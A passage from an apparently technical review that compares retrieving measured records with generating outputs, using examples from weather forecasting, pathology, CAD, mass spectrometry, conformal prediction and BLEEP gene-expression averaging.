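The third way is to let a neural network learn which features matter. Hu and colleagues trained one on sets of three past forecasts. In each set, the weather that followed was similar for the first two forecasts and different for the third. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third farther away. The network can use all the variables without anyone choosing weights, and it generally predicted wind speed and sunlight better than the older distance formula did. Its predictions also improved more than the formula's when the archive was larger.

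Learned features are probably the best of the three remedies, because they discard what is irrelevant to the forecast rather than whatever makes a close match hard to find. But what is irrelevant depends on what is being forecast. A network trained on wind speed isn't trained to distinguish a wet day from a dry one with the same wind, so its matches may be poor for forecasting rain.

Chattopadhyay, Nabizadeh and Hassanzadeh (2020), in *Analog forecasting of extreme-causing weather patterns using deep learning*, trained neural networks to learn from similar past patterns without returning those patterns. The networks use the pressure pattern about 5 kilometres above the ground to predict in which of four parts of North America, if any, a heat wave or cold spell will start one to five days later. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For cold spells, the best network was right 69% of the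 time one day ahead and 45% five days ahead. For heat waves, it was right 62% and 41% of the time. Training it on about a quarter of the examples lowered its winter accuracy by at most 4.7 percentage points.

The data came from a climate model's simulations, so forecasts of real weather might be less accurate. Still, the small loss suggests that learning one distinction takes far fewer examples than finding a near-copy of the whole atmosphere. However, the forecaster no longer gets a past case to inspect.

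### Rare diseases

Medical archives have the same problem, and it is worst for rare diseases. If a disease appears in one case in 100,000, an archive needs about 300,000 cases for a 95% chance of containing at least one example. An archive of a million cases would contain about ten.

Ten examples may be enough if the disease always looks much the same. If it varies in only two ways, the formula puts the nearest example about 0.28 from a new case. If it varies in 20 ways, the distance is about 0.87, so even the best example of the right disease is likely to be a poor match. These distances are rough, because ten records are far too few for the formula to be precise. Pooling the archives of 20 hospitals would bring the number of examples to 200. That would cut the distance to 0.06 for a disease that varies in two ways, but only to 0.75 for one that varies in 20. The search would also have to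 account for differences in stains and scanners between the hospitals.

Common diseases make this worse because their records can fill the top results. A disease with 10,000 records is much more likely than a rare one to have a record that happens to resemble the query. The search then returns the common disease unless the rare one is distinctive enough. This fits the salivary gland results of Roesel and colleagues, where every model found the match for one rare type of tumour and none did for another.

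High overall coverage can hide these gaps. An archive could have a close match for 99% of a hospital's queries but for almost none of those about rare diseases, with which doctors have the least experience. Unless the system can refuse to answer, it will return a case of a common disease for these patients.

### Whether a generator needs a match

A generator can produce output that is not in the archive, but it is also limited by the finite collection it was trained on. For a query unlike anything in that collection, it relies on some pattern in the data continuing to hold.

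When a query falls outside the records, either the nearest record or a model's extrapolation can be more accurate, as wind turbines show. A turbine's power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed up to about 12 metres per second and then levels off. If the records stop at 8 metres per second and the query is 10, the nearest record gives only about half the true power, while a model that has learned the cube rule gets it right. If the records stop at 12 and the query is 15, the nearest record is right and the model predicts almost twice the true power. The user can't tell from the records which case applies. The theorems about breadth describe a similar tradeoff, in which an algorithm that goes further beyond its examples takes a greater risk of being wrong.

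Extreme weather is the clearest case in which retrieval must fall short, because a system that returns past states cannot return a storm stronger than any in its archive. If the climate is stable, the chance that next year's strongest storm will be stronger than any in an archive of *n* years is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 17% for five years and 2% for 50. In a warming climate, new heat records will be more common than this. Hu and colleagues cite findings that analog ensembles are systematically biased when predicting extreme winds and heat waves.

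A model that computes its output could in principle predict a record storm, but it won't necessarily do so when one is coming. Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their networks on heat waves, but they chose the test events at random from the same simulations as the training events, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the networks would predict a heat wave stronger than any in the training data.

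For ordinary weather, an early comparison favoured the archive. *Probabilistic Forecasting using Deep Generative Models* (Fanfarillo, Roozitalab and colleagues, 2019) replaced an analog ensemble's archive with a generative model trained on the same year of forecasts and observations from around State College, Pennsylvania. Given a new forecast, the model generated 21 possible observations. Its wind speed forecasts were somewhat less accurate than the real analogues at almost every lead time, though the test covered only seven days. However, the generative approach needed no search and less storage. The models for 50 locations took up less than 7 megabytes, while an archive would need about 30 megabytes for one year and 900 for thirty. Generative models have improved greatly since 2019, so the gap in accuracy may not have lasted.

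More recent work combines the two approaches. Global forecasts are too coarse to show how a valley or coastline changes the local weather. Miralles (2026), in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, describes a system that fills in this detail for the Nordic region, on a grid with points 2.5 kilometres apart. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network computes a single best estimate of the regional weather from the global data.
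2. The system searches an archive of 1,000 past dates for the 64 with the most similar large-scale weather, and picks 20 of them at random.
3. For each of the 20, it retrieves a map of what the network's estimate got wrong on that date.
4. A generative model adjusts each of these error maps to suit the present weather, and the system adds the results to the estimate. This gives 20 possible versions of the regional weather.

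The generative model works much like a diffusion model, except that it starts from a real error map instead of pure noise. In training, it receives a mixture of a retrieved map *F*₀ and the correct map *F*₁,

*F*ₜ = (1 − *t*) · *F*₀ + *t* · *F*₁

and learns to predict the change *F*₁ − *F*₀. The archive therefore doesn't need to contain a close match, only a useful place to start.

Miralles tested the value of retrieval by training the model with different starting points and comparing the results on 32 dates. Starting from similar past dates gave smaller errors than starting from random past dates or pure noise, and more realistic spatial patterns than pure noise. Using the retrieved maps without adjusting them was worse, so the generative step also helped. But starting from artificial noise with realistic correlations between places gave smaller errors than retrieval, and its only reported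 disadvantage was less realistic fine detail. So most of the archive's contribution to accuracy seems to have come from general weather statistics, which the system could have had without looking up any particular day.

In a larger test on 96 dates from 2025, the 20 versions together improved on the single estimate for all 81 weather variables. The system could go beyond its archive, but it overestimated the extremes. The top 0.2% of humidity values were about 40–60% too high at three altitudes, and the heaviest rain was also too heavy.

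### Tissue on request

In pathology, a generator can produce images of tissue with features that a user specifies. *GESTALT* (Ho, Graikos and Samaras, 2026) reverses the task of the liver example and computes an H&E image from gene activity. One network takes the gene activity and positions of all the cells in a small area and predicts the embedding that a pathology foundation model would give the tissue. A diffusion model, PixCell, then turns this embedding into an image. The gene activity can come from a statistical model, so a user can specify a cell type, a number of cells or a mixture of types.

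In one experiment, the researchers started from a real area with 19 cells, mostly T cells, a type of immune cell, and added cells until there were 66. The number of nuclei that software counted in GESTALT's generated images rose with every step, from 32 to 79. In real images with 19 and 66 measured cells, the same software counted 14 and 72, so GESTALT seems to draw too many nuclei when generating sparse tissue. In another experiment, the researchers kept 36 cells in place and changed only the proportion of melanoma cells to T cells. The nuclei became larger and paler as the melanoma share grew, which also happens in real tissue.

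These requests stayed within the range of the data. Real areas of this tissue contained up to 81 cells, and the researchers found real images close to each requested number for comparison. An archive could therefore have supplied images for the same requests, but it could not have changed one feature and left everything else as it was, because two real pieces of tissue always differ in other ways. Generation has a real advantage here, at least for exploring how a single change would look. But nobody can check the invented tissue against a specimen, and it varies less than real tissue. The average cosine similarity between the embeddings was 0.82 for 40 invented melanoma areas and 0.66 for 40 real ones.

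Ho and colleagues also tested GESTALT on real tissue that differed increasingly from its training data. When the test and training areas came from the same slides, the cosine similarity between predicted and correct embeddings was 0.81 to 0.86. When GESTALT was trained on diseased lungs and tested on two healthy patients, the similarity was 0.73 and 0.66. For breast tissue from a different study, it was 0.40 to 0.48. So the generator also depends on having seen something similar, but it doesn't show the user how far away the nearest training example was.

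Even so, GESTALT did better on the healthy lungs than a simple retrieval method. That method found the ten training areas with the most similar gene activity, averaged their embeddings and gave the average to the same image generator. GESTALT had FID scores of 46 and 90 for the two patients, compared with 70 and 97 for the retrieval method. FID is a standard measure of how much a set of images differs from real ones, and lower is better. But averaging ten embeddings may blur the differences between them, and the researchers did not test returning the single best-matching real image.

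### Counting failures in engineering

A comparison can favour either approach depending on how it treats failed outputs. *MIRAGE-CAD* (Zhan, 2026) tests this on engineering parts, using a system that takes a part's shape or description and writes a program to build it. One network writes a construction plan, and another turns the plan into a program. For comparison, Zhan replaced the generated plan with the plan of the most similar part in the training data. The second network still wrote the program, so only the plan was returned verbatim.

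The test left four whole families of parts, 2,923 parts, out of the training data. With retrieved plans, at least 97.6% of the programs built a solid object, whatever the input type. With generated plans, between 45% and 62% did.

Zhan then measured how well the results matched the intended shapes when the input was a geometry file. The score reflects how many points sampled from the two surfaces lie within 1% of the part's size of each other. Because the points are sampled at random, even a part compared with itself scores only about 0.24. Both methods produced a scorable shape for 1,330 parts. For these parts, the median score was 0.162 for generation and 0.111 for retrieval, and generation scored higher on 982 parts and lower on 347. When Zhan included all 2,923 parts and scored failures as zero, retrieval did better, with a mean of 0.099 compared with 0.066 for generation.

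Which result matters depends on what happens after a failure. An engineer will notice when a program builds nothing, and can try again or draw the part by hand, but may not notice a valid part with the wrong shape. On parts made by human designers, the retrieval method typically produced objects only 58% of the correct size, while the generated objects were almost exactly the correct size. Scoring every failure as zero treats an obvious failure as at least as bad as a hidden one, which is reasonable for measuring how often a system is useful but not how dangerous it is.

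The archive was also unusually favourable to retrieval. Even with four families left out, at least half of the test parts had a match in the training data whose plan used exactly the same set of operations. The parts came from a program that makes many variations on similar designs, so the archive had better coverage than the same number of unrelated designs would have had.

Better generators may be able to produce usable shapes both reliably and accurately. Zhan also tested CAD-Recode, an existing generator built to reconstruct parts from points on their surface, on 400 parts designed by humans. CAD-Recode and retrieval each produced a measurable shape for 392 of them, while Zhan's own generator did so for only 226. But on the parts where CAD-Recode and retrieval could be compared, the typical overlap with the correct shape was 94% for CAD-Recode and 16% for retrieval.

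## Putting an error rate on a match and refusing to answer

A search always ranks some record first, so a system whose archive has gaps needs a way to detect when its best match is too poor to use. The similarity score alone isn't enough to decide this, because a score of 0.8 may almost always mean a correct match in one archive and usually a wrong one in another. Mass spectrometry is a good test case because its users have estimated match error rates since the 2000s.

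### Identifying a molecule from its fragments

Chemists use mass spectrometers to identify unknown molecules, such as pollutants in water or drugs in blood. *MassSpecGym* (Bushuiev, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2024) describes how the instrument gives a molecule an electric charge, breaks it up, and records the mass-to-charge ratio and abundance of each kind of fragment. This record is called a spectrum, and one sample typically produces thousands of them.

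The most direct way to identify the molecule is to search a library of measured reference spectra from known molecules, which is verbatim return. The libraries are small and uneven in quality. Bushuiev and colleagues combined the largest public ones with their own measurements and got good spectra for only 29,000 molecules. Gupta, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Curation and Harmonization of Small-Molecule MS/MS Libraries in Spectraverse*, found spectra with missing details and chemically incoherent labels.

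Many systems search chemical structures instead of measured spectra, because structure databases such as PubChem list far more molecules (over 118 million). Most of these molecules have no measured spectrum, so some systems predict a spectrum for each candidate and compare it with the query spectrum. Others use the query spectrum to predict a fingerprint, a list of the substructures in the molecule, and compare it with the candidates' fingerprints. In both cases the returned molecule is a real database entry, but a model computed part of the evidence for the match. Premise 1 of the argument for retrieval, that someone measured the returned item, therefore holds only in part.

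A generative model can also write a structure from scratch, including one that no database lists.

Most spectra remain unidentified. *Synthesis-driven reverse metabolomics reveals 3-hydroxy N-acyl amides as gut microbial molecules* reports that public reference libraries can identify roughly 8% of spectra across the major repositories, while an earlier version of the paper reported 14%. Some spectra go unidentified because of noise or differences between instruments, but many come from molecules that are not in the libraries.

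### Current accuracy

The MassSpecGym benchmark tests both approaches on molecules that differ from every training molecule by at least ten chemical bonds. In the retrieval task, the system ranks up to 256 candidates that have the same mass as the query or, in another version, the same chemical formula. In the generation task, it must produce the exact structure, but not the arrangement of the atoms in space. None of the generators that Bushuiev and colleagues tried in 2024 identified any molecule correctly.

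Many of the scores published since then were too high. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) found problems in at least 18 of 26 papers that used the benchmark. One program reached 99.7% on the retrieval task without using any spectra, because the correct molecules were written in a slightly different text format from the others. The score of the generator FRIGID fell from 18.3% to 9.1% when its developers stopped using training data chosen for its resemblance to the test molecules.

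The table shows this audit's corrected scores and two newer results. Xue, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *Auditing two-stage MS/MS molecular retrieval on MassSpecGym v1.5*, ranked candidates without knowing the formula. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MS-GPT*, generated structures with a language model trained on molecules.

| System | How it answers | Formula given | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
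| Random choice | Picks any candidate | Yes | 3% |
| MIST | Ranks candidates by predicted fingerprint | Yes | 40% |
| GLACIER | Ranks candidates by predicted spectrum | Yes | 39% |
| Xue and colleagues | Ranks candidates by learned similarity and possible fragments | No | 31% |
| FRIGID | Generates a structure | Yes | 9% |
| MS-GPT | Generates a structure | Yes | 10% |

Retrieval is right about four times as often as generation when the formula is known, but its task is much easier because the correct molecule is always among the candidates. The candidate lists also contain hints. Liu and colleagues found that PubChem's default order, which ignores the spectrum, puts the right molecule first 50% of the time, which is higher than any score in the table. This is probably because chemists have mostly measured common molecules, while many of the other candidates are obscure.

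Xue and colleagues checked how much their system relied on the spectrum by replacing every query with the average training spectrum. The system still got 13.75% right. The cues it used in place of the spectrum would be misleading for a sample that contains an obscure molecule, which is when a chemist most needs help.

### Estimating errors with decoys

A system that is right 40% of the time would be very useful if it could tell which 40%. The usual method comes from research on proteins, where the unknown molecules are peptides (short chains of amino acids). *Current challenges in software solutions for mass spectrometry-based quantitative proteomics* describes this target-decoy approach, which works as follows:

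1. For each real entry in the database, called a target, add a false one, called a decoy. For peptides, this can be the same sequence of amino acids in reverse.
2. Search the targets and decoys together, and keep the best match for each spectrum.
3. Choose a score threshold and count the matches above it.
4. Estimate the share of the target matches that are false as

false share ≈ decoy matches / target matches

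Suppose 1,000 target matches and 10 decoy matches score above the threshold. The decoys are not in the sample, so all 10 decoy matches are wrong. If a wrong match is equally likely to be to a target or a decoy, about 10 of the 1,000 target matches, or 1%, should also be wrong. Researchers adjust the threshold until this estimate is acceptable, typically between 1% and 5%, and the system gives no identification for anything that scores below it.

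The estimate applies to the whole list. Suppose lowering the threshold raises the number of target matches from 1,000 to 1,100 and the number of decoy matches from 10 to 30. The estimated false share of the whole list is then 2.7%, but about 20% of the 100 added target matches are probably wrong. The 2.7% is therefore probably too low for any one match near the threshold.

The assumption that wrong matches are split equally between targets and decoys is only approximately true. *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* (Lee, Park and Kim, 2022) found that the two probabilities were exactly equal for only about 1% to 5% of spectra, though they were close for most. Small deviations do little harm. If 60% of wrong matches landed on targets, 10 decoy matches would imply 15 wrong matches among 1,000 target matches, an error rate of 1.5% instead of 1%.

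Good decoys are harder to make for other small molecules, because there is no sequence to reverse. In *Significance estimation for large scale metabolomics annotations by spectral matching*, Scheubert, Hufsky and colleagues (2017) made false spectra. Their simplest method filled each decoy with random fragments from the library. A better one started from a tree diagram of how a real molecule breaks up. It moved the whole molecule's formula to a different point in the tree and recalculated the fragments from there, keeping the pieces lost at each step. The resulting spectrum has realistic losses but belongs to no known molecule.

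No single threshold suited all 70 public datasets analysed with the tree method. When a match had to share eight fragments with the query, a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.6 was most often enough for an estimated error rate of 1%. When it had to share only two, the similarity usually had to be 0.85 to 0.95. Compared with the default settings, adjusting the threshold changed the number of identifications by anywhere from a 92% decrease to a 57-fold increase.

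### Lookalikes of a missing molecule

Scheubert and colleagues also tested their estimates on spectra from known molecules. The better methods were fairly accurate overall, but all of them underestimated the error rate, giving estimates close to zero whenever the true rate was below 5%. An estimated error rate of 1% in the 70 datasets may therefore mean a true rate of around 5%.

This happened because the library lacked some of the query molecules but contained isomers of them, which have the same atoms arranged differently. Isomers can have very similar spectra, so the wrong matches scored highly. Because decoys rarely resemble the query this closely, most wrong matches near the top of the list are to targets. If nine out of ten wrong matches are to targets, 10 decoy matches imply 90 wrong target matches. Among 1,000 target matches, the true error rate is then 9% rather than the estimated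 1%. The estimate fails in the case that matters most for retrieval, when the archive lacks the right record but has a convincing wrong one.

Researchers can check claimed error rates with entrapment. They add entries that cannot be in the sample, such as proteins from another species, and treat every match to them as an error. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, examined three common ways to do this. One was invalid, one gave only a lower bound on the error rate, and one was valid but had little power to detect problems. According to *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control*, their work also showed that many leading protein tools do not control their error rates accurately.

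### Which spectra to refuse

A system can base its refusals on signals other than the similarity score. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, compared several such signals on MassSpecGym. They used five neural networks that together ranked the right molecule first for 13% of spectra and in the top 20 for 48%. They measured how well each signal picked out the errors on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means all the wrong answers are rejected first and 1 means the signal is no better than rejecting at random.

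For the first answer, the best signal was how widely the networks spread their probability over the candidates, which scored 0.35 (lower is better). The probability of the top candidate alone scored almost as well, at 0.37, and takes much less computation. The distance from the query's embedding to the nearest training examples was nearly useless, at 0.98. Several candidates can fit a spectrum equally well even when it is familiar, and there may be only one plausible candidate when it is not. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about predicting the properties of unfamiliar molecules.

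Jürgens and colleagues also let the user choose a maximum error rate. Their method uses cases with known answers to find a threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted cases below this maximum, with 99.9% confidence. When the maximum was 50% and an answer counted as correct if the right molecule was in the top 20, the system could answer for up to 87% of spectra. Meeting this limit required only a small improvement, because the error rate without any refusals was about 52%. When only the first answer counted, the system had to refuse most spectra because its first answer was wrong 87% of the time.

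The correct molecule was on every candidate list in this test too, so the results don't show how well the system would refuse when the right answer is missing.

### Conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction instead returns a set of answers for each query and guarantees that the set contains the right one with a frequency the user chooses.

Suppose a laboratory wants the set of candidates its system returns to include the right molecule 90% of the time. It takes 99 spectra from known molecules that it did not use for training. For each spectrum, it calculates how badly the right molecule fits, for example as 1 minus the similarity between the two. It uses the 90th smallest of these scores as its threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, the system returns every candidate that scores 0.4 or less for a new query. If three candidates score 0.1, 0.35 and 0.6, it returns the first two.

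This works if the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The right answer is in the set if its score is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the general proof. With *n* calibration cases and an accepted miss rate of *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where

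*k* = (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up

The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the laboratory can refuse to answer when a set is too large. It might accept sets with one molecule and send sets with 150 to an expert. But the 90% applies to all queries together, and sets with one molecule may contain the right answer less often than that.

Statisticians call this 90% "coverage". It is different from the archive's coverage, but limited by it. If the archive contains the right molecule for only 80% of queries, sets drawn from it cannot include the right molecule 90% of the time. A laboratory that calibrates only with molecules in its archive will not notice this limit.

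The promised rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. Suppose 90% of patients have common diseases, and the set contains the right diagnosis for 98% of them but for only 18% of the rest, who have rare diseases. The overall rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, which meets a promised rate of 90%. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) warns that hard cases can do much worse than the average, and cites a proof that, in general, no method can guarantee the rate for every individual case.

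A hospital can calibrate separately for each group of patients, but each group needs enough calibration cases. With eight cases, the 90% threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the set has to include every possible answer. Nine cases are enough in principle, but the threshold is then the largest of the nine scores, and one odd case can make it useless.

Even with more cases, the result depends on which ones the user happens to calibrate with. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) used the method to decide when a question-answering system should refuse. The system searched 950 text passages and refused if the closest passage was not similar enough to the question. They set the threshold so that at least 90% of answerable questions should pass, and repeated this with 2,000 random splits of 100 such questions.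 On average, 91% passed, but in the worst 2.5% of splits no more than about 77% did.

The system refused 88% of questions about topics missing from the archive, but only 28% of questions where the archive covered the topic and the relevant passage did not contain the answer. Such a question closely resembles the passage that fails to answer it, much as a missing molecule resembles its isomer. The conformal guarantee still held, because it covered only how many answerable questions would pass and set no limit on how many unanswerable ones would.

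### A new hospital or instrument

Exchangeability usually fails when a system moves to a new place. Suppose the calibration scores were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, which puts the threshold for 90% coverage at about 0.45. If a new instrument produces noisier spectra and raises every score by 0.1, the set contains the right answer only when its score on the old instrument would have been 0.35 or less. Coverage then falls from 90% to 70%, and nothing in the output shows the drop.

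*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves a limit on how far the error rate can rise above the guaranteed rate. The limit depends on how much the distribution of the scores changes when a calibration case and the new case are swapped. A small change keeps the limit low, but a hospital generally can't measure the change without local cases whose answers it knows. Recalibrating on those cases restores the guarantee, though the system may then refuse to answer almost every case, as ZoomTrace did on a new slide collection.

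### Refusal by generators

Conformal prediction works whether an answer is retrieved from an archive or generated, because it needs only a score for how well an answer fits and some cases with known answers. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiation doses that a model computes for cancer patients, and *Conformal Graph Prediction with Z-Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2026) applies it to models that generate a molecule's structure as text from a spectrum.

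Decoys are harder to use with a generator, which has no list of entries to add them to. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) gets around this for a model that generates peptide sequences. The researchers took spectra that a database search had identified with high confidence. They counted a generated sequence as wrong if it explained the spectrum clearly worse than the database's answer did. They used these counts to set a confidence threshold for a 1% error rate, then applied that threshold to all spectra, including those the database search could not identify.

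That last step is risky because the spectra a database can identify tend to be the easy ones. In *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow*, Mabona, Eloff and colleagues (2025) tested a similar threshold on human cells and found that the error rate exceeded the 5% target.

Their alternative, Winnow, uses a neural network to estimate the probability that each generated sequence is correct. Its inputs include the generator's own confidence, the gap between its best and second-best sequences, and the number of expected fragments that appear in the spectrum. The estimated error rate of a list is the average of its sequences' error probabilities. For example, three sequences with a 99%, 97% and 92% probability of being correct have an estimated error rate of (1% + 3% + 8%)/3 = 4%.

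On the human cells, Winnow's error rate was close to the 5% target. The researchers counted a sequence as correct if it occurs in a known human protein, but such a sequence can still be wrong for that spectrum. Winnow learned from spectra that a database search had identified, so this generator still depended on an archive to learn when to refuse, though not to produce its answers.

Like retrieval systems, Winnow has trouble with new conditions. Its estimates were very accurate for a dataset from a worm it had not seen in training, but less accurate, though cautious, for an immunology dataset with many peptides of a type that made up less than 1% of the training data. Mabona and colleagues trained it on the output of a single generator and on spectra from one type of instrument.

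## Averages of measured records

A system can find a close enough record, rightly decide to answer, and still change the record before anyone sees it. Premise 4 of the argument for retrieval requires the record to reach the user unaltered, but many retrieval systems alter records by design. For example, a well-known method for predicting gene activity from tissue images averages 50 real profiles because the average is much more accurate than any single profile.

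### How BLEEP predicts a profile

The method is BLEEP (Bi-modal Embedding for Expression Prediction), which Xie and colleagues developed in 2023 on the four liver slices from the earlier example. It works in four steps:

1. One neural network turns each patch into an embedding, and another turns each gene profile into an embedding of the same length.
2. Training adjusts both networks so that a patch's embedding lies close to that of its own profile and far from those of other profiles. This is called contrastive training. In its usual form it would also push apart two spots with nearly identical tissue, so BLEEP uses softer targets that let similar spots stay close.
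3. For a new patch, the system computes the embedding and finds the 50 profiles in the archive that lie closest to it.
4. It averages these profiles gene by gene. The default gives all 50 the same weight.

Xie and colleagues tested BLEEP on the slice they had held back. For each gene, they calculated the correlation between predicted and measured activity across the slice's spots, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.217 for eight genes that mark particular cell types. For the 50 most active and the 50 most variable genes, the averages were 0.175 and 0.173, though two tables in the paper disagree about which average belongs to which set. Two earlier models, HisToGene and ST-Net, compute the profile directly from the image by regression, and neither exceeded 0.126 on any of the three sets.

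BLEEP was a clear improvement in 2023, but a correlation of 0.217 means the predictions account for less than 5% of the variation between spots. Correlations were far higher for a few genes, including *CYP3A4*, which reached 0.74, probably because its activity depends on the tissue's distance from the liver's central veins, which is visible in the image.

The test was also easy, because the slices were consecutive and only 16 micrometres thick, so the archive contained the tissue directly above and below the test slice. The researchers had also rescaled the data and statistically corrected all four slices together before setting one aside, so even a single profile from this archive is a processed version of what the instrument recorded.

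### Why an average is not a measurement

If two retrieved profiles show a gene at 0 and at 10, their average is 5, a value that perhaps no liver cell has. If the archive stores logarithms, as BLEEP's does, the average is about 2.3 in the original units, which nobody measured either. But a spot usually covers several cells, so a real spot could also show 5 because half of its cells have the gene switched on. Someone who sees only the average can't tell whether it reflects one mixed spot or two different spots, each with only one kind of cell.

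The problem is worse when several genes are considered together. If one cell type expresses only gene A and another only gene B, averaging their profiles gives a profile in which both genes are half active, which a biologist might mistake for a new cell type. Averaging also hides extremes. Suppose a doctor acts when a gene's level exceeds 7, and among patients whose tissue resembles the query, half have a level of 10 and half have a level of 0. The average is 5, which is below the threshold even though half of the patients are above it.

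An average presented as the tissue's gene profile is, strictly speaking, a fabrication, because nobody measured that profile. The same numbers are an accurate summary if the system presents them as the average of 50 named spots. The label tells the user what kind of mistake to look for. The same applies to a caption that blends several experts' captions.

### Noise and blur

BLEEP averages because single profiles are noisy. Let *σ*² be the variance of a gene's activity among spots that look the same, whether it comes from biology or from the instrument. If the system averages *k* independent neighbours, the expected squared error is

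*σ*² · (1 + 1/*k*) + blur²

The 1 stands for the query's deviation from what is typical of such tissue. No search can predict this deviation from the image. The 1/*k* is the noise left in the average. The blur is the difference between what is typical of the neighbours and of the query.

Without blur, the error with one neighbour is 2*σ*², the same as for a single draw from a perfect generator. It falls to 1.1*σ*² with ten neighbours, 1.02*σ*² with 50 and 1.01*σ*² with 100. Most of the reduction comes from the first ten neighbours, while the blur tends to keep growing because each additional neighbour is less similar to the query. In the extreme case, a system that averaged all 6,992 spots would return the same profile for every patch.

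The same reasoning predicts how the correlation should change. If a single neighbour's correlation with the truth is *ρ*, and there is no blur, the average of *k* neighbours should reach

*ρ* / √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*k*)

The expression under the root is the variance of the predictions divided by the true variance. The comparison below uses the correlation of 0.079 that Xie and colleagues measured on the marker genes for the single nearest profile.

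| Profiles averaged | Expected correlation without blur | Measured correlation | Expected share of the true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.179 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.217 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.215 | 9% |

The calculation is rough, because it treats an average over eight genes as one gene and the 0.079 is uncertain. But the measured values follow it closely at first and then drop below it, as expected if blur increases. The calculation also suggests that most of BLEEP's accuracy comes from cancelling noise, because the nearest profile alone did worse than either regression model on the marker genes. When the researchers gave more weight to closer profiles, the correlation dropped to 0.186. The closest profiles were apparently not much better than the others, so favoring them mainly brought back noise.

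The last column shows the drawback of averaging, which necessarily shrinks the differences between spots. Xie and colleagues found that BLEEP generally underestimates the variance. The regression models underestimated it more, with predictions close to each gene's mean.

Averaging also changes the apparent relationships between genes. Xie and colleagues found stronger correlations between genes in BLEEP's predictions than in the measured data. Suppose two genes each owe 20% of their variance to the same tissue gradient and 80% to independent variation. Their correlation is 0.2 in single profiles but about 0.93 in averages of 50. The higher correlation reveals a real relationship if the 80% was instrument noise, but greatly overstates the relationship if the 80% was real variation between cells. Xie and colleagues raise both possibilities, and the averages alone don't show which is right.

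They also suggest adding BLEEP's predicted profiles to the archive to improve later predictions. This would put averages among the measurements, so even a system that returned records verbatim could return a profile that nobody measured.

### Showing the neighbours

A system can give the biologist the individual profiles along with their average. If 25 neighbours have a gene at 0 and 25 have it at 10, the biologist can see that the tissue's appearance doesn't determine the gene's level. If all 50 are near 5, the average is probably a good description. Each value is also linked to a spot and a donor, so the biologist can check whether the neighbours agree only because they come from the same person.

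This takes more work to use, because fifty profiles of 3,467 genes contain over 170,000 numbers and most analysis software expects one profile per spot. A designer could show each gene's average and its range across the neighbours, with a link to the records themselves. Another option is to return the measured profile closest to the average. Its combination of expression levels would be real, but it would also carry the noise of one spot. BLEEP's published tests don't include this option.

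### Sampling profiles with Stem

*Diffusion Generative Modeling for Spatially Resolved Gene Expression Inference from Histology Images* also starts from the problem that similar-looking patches can have different gene profiles, because cells of one type may be in different states and the instrument adds noise. The paper argues that a method that gives one answer per image is therefore solving the wrong problem. Its diffusion model, Stem, takes embeddings of the patch from two pathology foundation models and generates gene profiles that the patch could have. For the gene that is either 0 or 10, a good model of this kind would return each value about half the time and would rarely return 5.

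They also object to correlation as a measure of success. Correlation ignores scale, so predictions of 1, 1.1 and 1.2 match true values of 0, 10 and 20 perfectly. The developers found that giving every gene in a spot the same value, the spot's mean activity, also produced surprisingly high correlations. They therefore added a measure called relative variation distance (RVD). For each gene it takes

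(predicted variance − true variance)² / (true variance)²

and averages the result over all genes. A score of 0 means that each gene varies as much in the predictions as in the tissue, and a model that predicts the same value everywhere scores 1.

The comparison of Stem with BLEEP used one held-out slide from each of four datasets. The table gives the results for sets of 200 or 300 genes that are both active and variable.

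| Dataset | Correlation, BLEEP / Stem | Mean squared error, BLEEP / Stem | RVD, BLEEP / Stem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human kidney | 0.31 / 0.43 | 1.53 / 1.35 | 0.22 / 0.08 |
| Human breast cancer | 0.57 / 0.60 | 1.24 / 1.07 | 0.60 / 0.07 |
| Human prostate cancer | 0.32 / 0.38 | 2.48 / 1.49 | 0.42 / 0.20 |
| Mouse brain | 0.16 / 0.28 | 1.59 / 1.48 | 0.24 / 0.07 |

Stem did better on every measure here. When software grouped the spots of the breast cancer slide by their predicted profiles, Stem's predictions separated invasive cancer from normal glands, while BLEEP's put both in the same group.

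However, one held-out slide is little evidence, and most of these slides were not from new patients. The prostate dataset has 23 samples from two men and the mouse dataset has 14 samples from four animals, so the training data included tissue from the same individuals as the held-out slide. The kidney dataset was the only one in which almost every slide came from a different person.

Stem's developers also built a simpler retrieval system that found neighbours with an existing foundation model, UNI, and averaged their profiles. This system's squared error on the kidney slide was 1.38, nearly as good as Stem's 1.35, although its correlation was only 0.29. So part of BLEEP's disadvantage in squared error probably came from its older image network.

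RVD doesn't check whether the variation occurs at the right spots. Randomly shuffling the true profiles among the spots would give a perfect score of 0. Returning the single nearest real profile should also score well, since the outputs would be real profiles with realistic variation. The RVD results are therefore a good argument against averaging, but they aren't by themselves an argument for generating.

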